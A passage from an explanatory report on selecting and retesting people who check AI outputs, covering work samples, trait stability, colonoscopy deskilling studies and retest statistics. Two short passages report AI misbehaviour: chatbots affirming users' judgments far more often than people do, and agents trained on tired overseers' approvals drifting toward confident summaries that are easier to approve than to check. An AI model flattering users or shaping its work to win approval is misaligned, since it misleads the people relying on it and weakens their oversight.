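Spotting an error helps only if someone then corrects it. Suppose reviewers spot 70% of errors, but only 80% of those get corrected, because the others need a manager's approval or the deadline has passed. The organisation then corrects 56% of all errors. Hiring with the illustrative work sample would raise this to about 65%. Keeping the same staff but correcting 95% of the errors they spot would raise it to about 67%.

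Isabella Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, goes further and argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people. Drawing on research by Pakarinen and Huising, she treats expertise as something professionals produce by working together rather than a skill they carry from one workplace to another. She discusses three such relationships.

Reviewers need contact with colleagues. An AI's confident answer may discourage a professional from asking someone else, and Banks cites a finding that leading chatbots affirm users' judgments 49% more often than people do. A reviewer who gets used to agreement may also become less willing to hear criticism. Reviewers also need contact with developers, because overriding biased outputs doesn't fix the system that produces them. And they need to hear from the people their decisions affect. The patients who told Healthwatch about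 errors in their notes could correct things that no reviewer would have known were wrong.

Taken literally, this account implies that testing people individually is nearly pointless. The German air traffic control results count against that, since work samples predicted later performance and team exercises didn't. Banks's essay is also theoretical and doesn't measure how many errors better relationships would prevent. It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that a good checker who has nobody to ask and no way to report a recurring fault will achieve less than their test score suggests.

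Faas and colleagues give similar advice, drawing on research on job design. Their workshop participants wanted clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. The researchers link these wishes to a model in which good work is stimulating, builds mastery, allows autonomy, connects people and makes tolerable demands. They didn't test whether people in such jobs catch more errors, but good reviewers will probably leave a job that bores them.

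Before paying for a hiring test, an employer should check what happened to the last 20 errors its reviewers reported. If several still reached customers, finding better reviewers isn't the most urgent need.

### Comparing the gains

The next table compares three remedies by how many more errors out of 100 a reviewer would catch. For the two kinds of screening, it assumes that applicants catch 70% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the employer hires the top fifth.

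| Remedy | Likely gain | Cost | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition questionnaire | 1 error (−1 to 3) | A few minutes per applicant | Fairly good evidence that the gain is small |
| Work sample | 7 to 11 errors | About 150 hours to build, plus three hours per applicant | Good evidence from other jobs, none yet from AI review |
| Metacognitive feedback | 5 errors (0 to 11) | Software, plus a few seconds of reading per note | One experiment, which didn't measure error detection |

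The range for the questionnaire comes from the larger student study by Pitts and colleagues. The lower figure for the work sample uses the validity of 0.33 that Sackett and colleagues estimate for work samples in general, and the higher figure uses the illustrative 0.53. The figure for feedback rests on the large assumption that feedback would raise error detection as much as it raised scores on the fractions test.

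The work sample has the largest expected gain, but the gain comes slowly. If a fifth of the reviewers leave each year and the hospital uses the work sample to hire all their replacements, an 11-point gain per hire raises the team's average by only about 2 points in the first year. Feedback could reach everyone within weeks, and it is the only one of the three remedies that helps an employer who can't choose among applicants.

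Feedback takes time, however. If a reviewer checks 40,000 outputs a year and spends ten seconds on a note after each one, the notes take 111 hours a year. A weekly summary would take almost no time, but it differs more from what Maier and colleagues tested.

Feedback on whether each decision was right might achieve more. It contributed to the 22-point improvement on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted to an adviser's record only when they got this feedback. Employers can rarely give it on real work, but they can give it on planted errors. A hospital that builds a bank of test summaries can use it for training and feedback as well as hiring, as long as it sets aside some summaries for applicants and never shows them to current staff.

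## Whether traits and skills last under prolonged AI use

An employer tests applicants once, but the people it hires may then work with AI every day for years. Their hiring scores stay useful as long as the highest scorers remain better checkers than the others. But the number of errors the team catches also depends on its average checking ability, which could fall even if the team's ranking stayed the same.

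### Rank, average and habit

Rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another, measured by correlating scores from two occasions. It can differ a lot from stability in the average. *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* followed 244 medical students over six years. On average, they became much more agreeable (by 0.72 standard deviations), while their openness hardly changed. But individual students' openness still shifted a good deal relative to their peers, with scores from the first and sixth years correlating at only 0.62. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.50.

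Prolonged AI use could affect a reviewer's traits, skills or habits. Suppose a reviewer enjoys working out why two entries in a patient's record conflict (a trait), can recognise a dangerous dose (a skill that needs practice), and opens the record before approving each AI summary (a habit). After a year of mostly correct summaries, the reviewer may stop opening records but still recognise the dose when somebody points to it. A reminder or feedback might restore the habit within a day, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

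### How stable the three traits are

The evidence for stability is by far the best for cognitive ability. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, pooled 205 studies that had tested 87,408 people more than once. They estimate a correlation of 0.76 between scores for 20-year-olds tested five years apart. Stability stays high from late adolescence into old age. It falls as the interval between tests grows, but levels off after about five years.

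That estimate covers many abilities, and fluid intelligence may be slightly less stable than most. In a conference summary of the meta-analysis, Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) reported that abilities requiring effortful processing, including fluid reasoning, were less stable than knowledge. On average, these abilities also start to decline after young adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing. A reviewer will probably score lower on reasoning at 50 than at 25, but may rank about the same among people of the same age.

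The evidence on need for cognition mostly comes from young people. Lavrijsen, Aerts and colleagues (2024), in *Becoming a “Hungry Mind”*, found a correlation of 0.50 between Flemish pupils' scores in Grade 7 and Grade 11, after correcting for measurement error. By Grade 11, 1,567 of the 3,409 pupils were still in the study. Those who left earliest had started 0.41 standard deviations below those who stayed to the end.

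| Trait | People | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Estimate for age 20, from 205 studies | 5 years | 0.76 |
| Need for cognition | Children aged about 8 | 1 year | 0.56 |
| Need for cognition | Adolescents aged about 16 | 2.5 years | 0.59 |
| Need for cognition | Flemish pupils, aged about 13 at first | About 3.5 years | 0.50 |
| Need for cognition | Sadowski and Gülgöz's retest | 7 weeks | 0.88 |

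If scores follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.76 means that someone in the top fifth has about a 61% chance of still being there at the second test. With a correlation of 0.50 the chance is 44%, and with no correlation it is 20%. Personality becomes more stable during adolescence, so the correlation for adults' need for cognition over several years probably lies between 0.50 and 0.88.

There is no comparably solid figure for the stability of propensity to trust. Psychologists define it as a lasting tendency, but that isn't evidence that people keep their rank relative to others over time. People may also come to interpret the questions differently. Someone asked about "automated agents" in 2019 might have thought of a satnav or a phone menu, and would now think of a chatbot, so their answer could change even if they hadn't. Employers should treat the score's long-term stability as unknown.

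### Why older figures may not carry over

Most of these figures describe people who didn't use AI every day. The Flemish study began in 2017, so its pupils probably reached Grade 11 a year before ChatGPT appeared. Stability also depends partly on people's environment, and a job in which AI does much of the reasoning is a new environment. Breit and colleagues cite an analysis of twin and adoption studies in which genes accounted for up to 75% of the stability of cognitive ability in adulthood, and the environment accounted for the rest.

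How much this would disturb people's ranks depends on how evenly AI affects them. If everyone lost the same amount, the correlation between old and new scores would stay at 0.76, although the average had fallen. If people's losses varied and had nothing to do with their original scores, the correlation would become

0.76 / √(1 + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the losses divided by the standard deviation the later scores would have had without AI. With s at 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.68. With s at 1, it falls to 0.54, and a hiring score would soon say much less about who reasons best.

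Losses might also be largest among people whose scores were low to begin with. People who enjoy thinking may keep working through problems alongside the AI, while those who don't may leave the problems to it. The ranking would then stay the same but the gap would widen, making the original score more useful.

Need for cognition could plausibly fall if AI takes over the work that people find satisfying. Lavrijsen and colleagues describe a theory that it grows when people repeatedly find thinking rewarding. They also cite an experiment in which a short programme to train young children's cognitive abilities raised their need for cognition by about 0.21 standard deviations, but the gain had vanished three months later. This result can't show how years of daily AI use would affect adults.

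### Why heavy users may differ already

Shaw and Nave, Pitts and colleagues, and Cau and Spano each measured need for cognition only once, so their data can't show whether it changes with AI use. The long-running studies of colonoscopy and mathematics described below measured skills rather than traits. It is therefore still unknown whether months of AI use alter any of the three traits.

A survey taken on one day can't show whether prolonged AI use weakens thinking, because a correlation between heavy use and weaker thinking could arise in several ways. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a lower need for cognition opened the chatbot more often. A few minutes of use can hardly have lowered the trait. People who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more, or months of using AI at home may already have changed them. A third factor, such as a job with impossible deadlines, could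 both increase AI use and leave people too tired to enjoy hard problems.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions a study in which brain recordings showed less neural engagement in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT than in people who wrote without AI. This suggests that the ChatGPT users put less effort into the essay, but it doesn't show that they had become less able or less willing to think.

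A large employer could test whether traits last under prolonged AI use by giving AI to some teams six months before others, in random order. It would measure the traits at the start and again just before the second group gets access. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 390 people in each group, or about 140 if it adjusts for the first scores and they correlate at 0.8 with the second. Both numbers assume that individuals are randomised, so randomising whole teams would require more people. The employer would also have to follow up people who leave, since low scorers dropped out of the Flemish study first.

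### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and a common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

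The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed per patient (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

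The centres' workload also grew during the study. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work may have given doctors less time or made them more tired. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment, and that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking.

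The results with AI give another reason for caution. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. The rates with and without AI would both fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it. The study can't separate these explanations, and its researchers described it as hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters.

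*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the study's rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

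| Doctors | When they worked without AI the second time | Detection before AI | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | On AI-free days, while still using AI on others | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | After the AI had gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | After the AI had gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

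Neither Norwegian group changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, lasting only while doctors still use AI for some of their patients. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. However, the experienced doctors had found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have mostly ignored it, in which case it would have had little effect on their skills. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the study lasted well over a year for most of them, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

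A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors did colonoscopies both with and without AI during the same period. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors over three years. In procedures without AI, doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve, and those who found few didn't change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that it took place at one hospital and that the research team included the AI's developers. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since all 19 were experienced.)

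Based on these studies, a large, lasting loss of detection skill seems unlikely, at least over a year or two, but skill could drop temporarily while people use AI.

### Whether the best detectors stay the best

For selection, whether doctors keep their ranking matters as much as whether their average changes. Pedersen and colleagues published each doctor's results, and the 13 doctors' detection rates before and after the period with AI correlate at about 0.78. This is encouraging for an employer who wants to hire on detection skill, but with so few doctors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.93. Part of the correlation may also come from doctors seeing the same kinds of patient in both periods, since a doctor who treats many older people will find more polyps each time.

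The published counts from Poland suggest that the best centre stayed the best but lost most of its lead. Its detection rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the lowest rate among the four centres fell only from 21.7% to 19.0%. AI might have made good and mediocre doctors more alike, which would reduce the value of selecting good ones, or the best centre may have had a lucky first period. In the Japanese study, the gap between strong and weak detectors widened.

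### Losing a skill and never learning it

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue on theoretical grounds that AI might erode skills more than older automation. Skills that depend on thinking fade faster with disuse than physical ones. In a study they cite, pilots who had spent most of their careers with highly automated aircraft were only a little rusty at scanning the instruments and controlling the plane by hand, but did much worse at keeping track of where they were, planning the next steps and recognising failed instruments. AI takes over more of this kind of thinking than an autopilot does, so Macnamara and colleagues expect larger losses.

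Macnamara and colleagues also expect that people won't notice their skills fading. A surgeon who stops operating knows that their skills will fade, but one who operates with an AI's help keeps getting good results and gets no chance to find out how well they would do alone. If this is right, employers can't rely on reviewers to report that they are getting worse. Macnamara and colleagues wrote before the colonoscopy studies and knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills, so their argument rests mainly on evidence from older automation.

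People who learn a job with AI may have a different problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics learning platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and manipulate an on-screen graph. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, and there was no detectable change for ten-year-olds.

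On randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests, students' odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). A drop of this size would lower a 60% chance of a right answer to about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were getting help.

This is good evidence that students learned less of what they practised with AI available. But the study infers AI use from the type of problem instead of observing it, and it doesn't follow the same students over time, so it can't show who lost most or whether students' ranking changed. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised by Rismanchian and colleagues, supports the causal link. With unrestricted use of GPT-4, about 1,000 students did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in a later exam without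 it.

Learning with AI doesn't always have this effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better afterwards than conventionally trained ones, although the study included only six doctors. The colonoscopy AI marks a spot on the screen for the doctor to examine, while a chatbot can produce a finished answer. Employers should worry most about new reviewers who have never done the underlying work, such as a junior lawyer who has checked hundreds of AI-drafted briefs without writing one.

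### The argument that oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, makes the strongest claim about prolonged use, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer who mostly approves an agent's work has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise the task. Their knowledge and attention therefore decline, leaving them least prepared for the rare failure that most needs a person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

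They add that the damage could feed back into the AI. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents. A tired overseer may approve a confident summary without reading the plan behind it. Training on such approvals rewards confident summaries, so the agent's work becomes harder to check even as it gets easier to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents the way they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also think AI is improving too quickly for people to adjust in time.

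Their position paper presents no new data, and its general claim goes further than the colonoscopy results, which are mixed. The argument is most convincing for overseers who have stopped doing the task themselves and rarely see an error, and weaker for those who still do half of their cases unaided or find errors every day. The paper doesn't show that need for cognition or fluid intelligence declines, as opposed to practised skill and the habit of checking. Employers can still act before the argument is settled, because regular retests would reveal a decline whatever its cause.

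### How large a fall has to be

Scores vary from one test to the next even if nothing about the person has changed. The reliable change index compares the change in a score with this ordinary variation:

change / [SD × √(2(1 − r))]

SD is the standard deviation of scores among comparable people, and r is the test's reliability. The denominator is the typical difference between two scores from someone who hasn't changed. For such a person, the index falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance about 5% of the time.

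With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, the denominator is 10 × √0.4, or 6.3, so a score has to fall by more than about 12.4 points to count as a real decline. The threshold would be 8.8 points with a reliability of 0.9 and 17.5 with a reliability of 0.6. The reliability should come from two tests taken a week or two apart. A correlation over several years, such as 0.76 for cognitive ability, also reflects real changes, so using it would treat those changes as noise.

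The index misses many real declines. Someone whose true score fell by one standard deviation, or 10 points, would have only about a 35% chance of crossing the 12.4-point threshold. The index also raises false alarms when an employer tests many people. Among 40 reviewers who hadn't changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one would appear to have declined. One low score is therefore only a reason to test the person again.

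Two other effects can mislead an employer who compares a retest with the hiring score. People tend to do better the second time because they know what to expect, which can hide a decline. People hired for high scores also tend to score lower the next time, because some of them were lucky the first time. If an employer hires the top 20% of applicants on a test with a reliability of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 10, this second effect will lower the group's average by about 2.8 points on a retest even if nobody has changed.

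An employer can deal with both by preparing two versions of the test and having new staff take them a week apart, before they start using the AI. Half take version A first, and half take version B first. The results give the test's reliability, the average gain from practice and a baseline that isn't inflated by selection. If people gain an average of 4 points from practice, and one reviewer later scores 9 points below their first test, the fall to put into the formula is 13 points. Subtracting the average change among current AI users instead would also remove any decline they all share.

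### Running the retests

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. They argue that doctors may reasonably shift effort from tasks the AI does well to others, which is safe only if they keep the skills they need when the AI fails. For reviewers, a short test of unaided performance could have them find the important facts in source documents without an AI summary. Errors planted in their normal work can test their performance with AI.

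The first unaided retest could come after three months, since the decline in the Polish study appeared that quickly, and later ones could follow every six months. Scores on planted errors should be pooled over about six months, because chance has a large effect on a score based on only a few errors.

| Unaided test | Planted errors in live work | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
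| Steady | Steady | No sign of decline | Keep testing |
| Steady | Falling | The person can still do the work but checks less, or the job has become harder | Look at workload, give feedback, rotate tasks |
| Falling | Falling | The person may be losing the skill | Unaided practice, then another test |
| Falling | Steady | The AI or other tools make up for the loss | Unaided practice if the person must ever work without them |

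Before acting on one reviewer's results, the employer should check whether the whole team's results have fallen. If everyone catches fewer planted errors in the month after a new model arrives, the errors have probably become harder to see or the workload has grown, and retraining one reviewer would fix neither problem.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The choice should depend on how strong the evidence is that the reviewer's performance has fallen. A good reviewer who catches 80% of errors still misses one in five, so retraining people after every miss would mostly target reviewers who were just unlucky. A ten-minute break disrupts little work and may help anyone who is tired, but retraining should wait until a second test confirms the decline.

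They also propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs take no extra effort to collect, but people also get faster as they get better, so the employer should compare the signs with how many planted errors reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who expect to be judged this way will learn to leave documents open longer without reading them. The employer should decide who may see the results, and for what purpose, before collecting them.

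Both papers recommend regular practice without AI. Someone who checks discharge summaries, for example, could write a few from the patient's record, which exercises judgment about what matters as well as the ability to spot a wrong dose. Neither paper gives evidence on how much practice is enough, so an employer could start with half a day a month, about 2% of working time, and increase it for people whose unaided scores fall.

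If a score stays low after practice and better working conditions, the employer can move the person to lower-risk outputs or add a second reviewer while they rebuild the skill. Retesting need for cognition is of little use here. Given the standard deviation of 0.76 that Cau and Spano found and a reliability of 0.88, someone who scored 4.0 on the five-point scale would have to fall below about 3.3 for the drop to be clearly larger than measurement error, and even a drop that large would barely help predict how many errors they catch.
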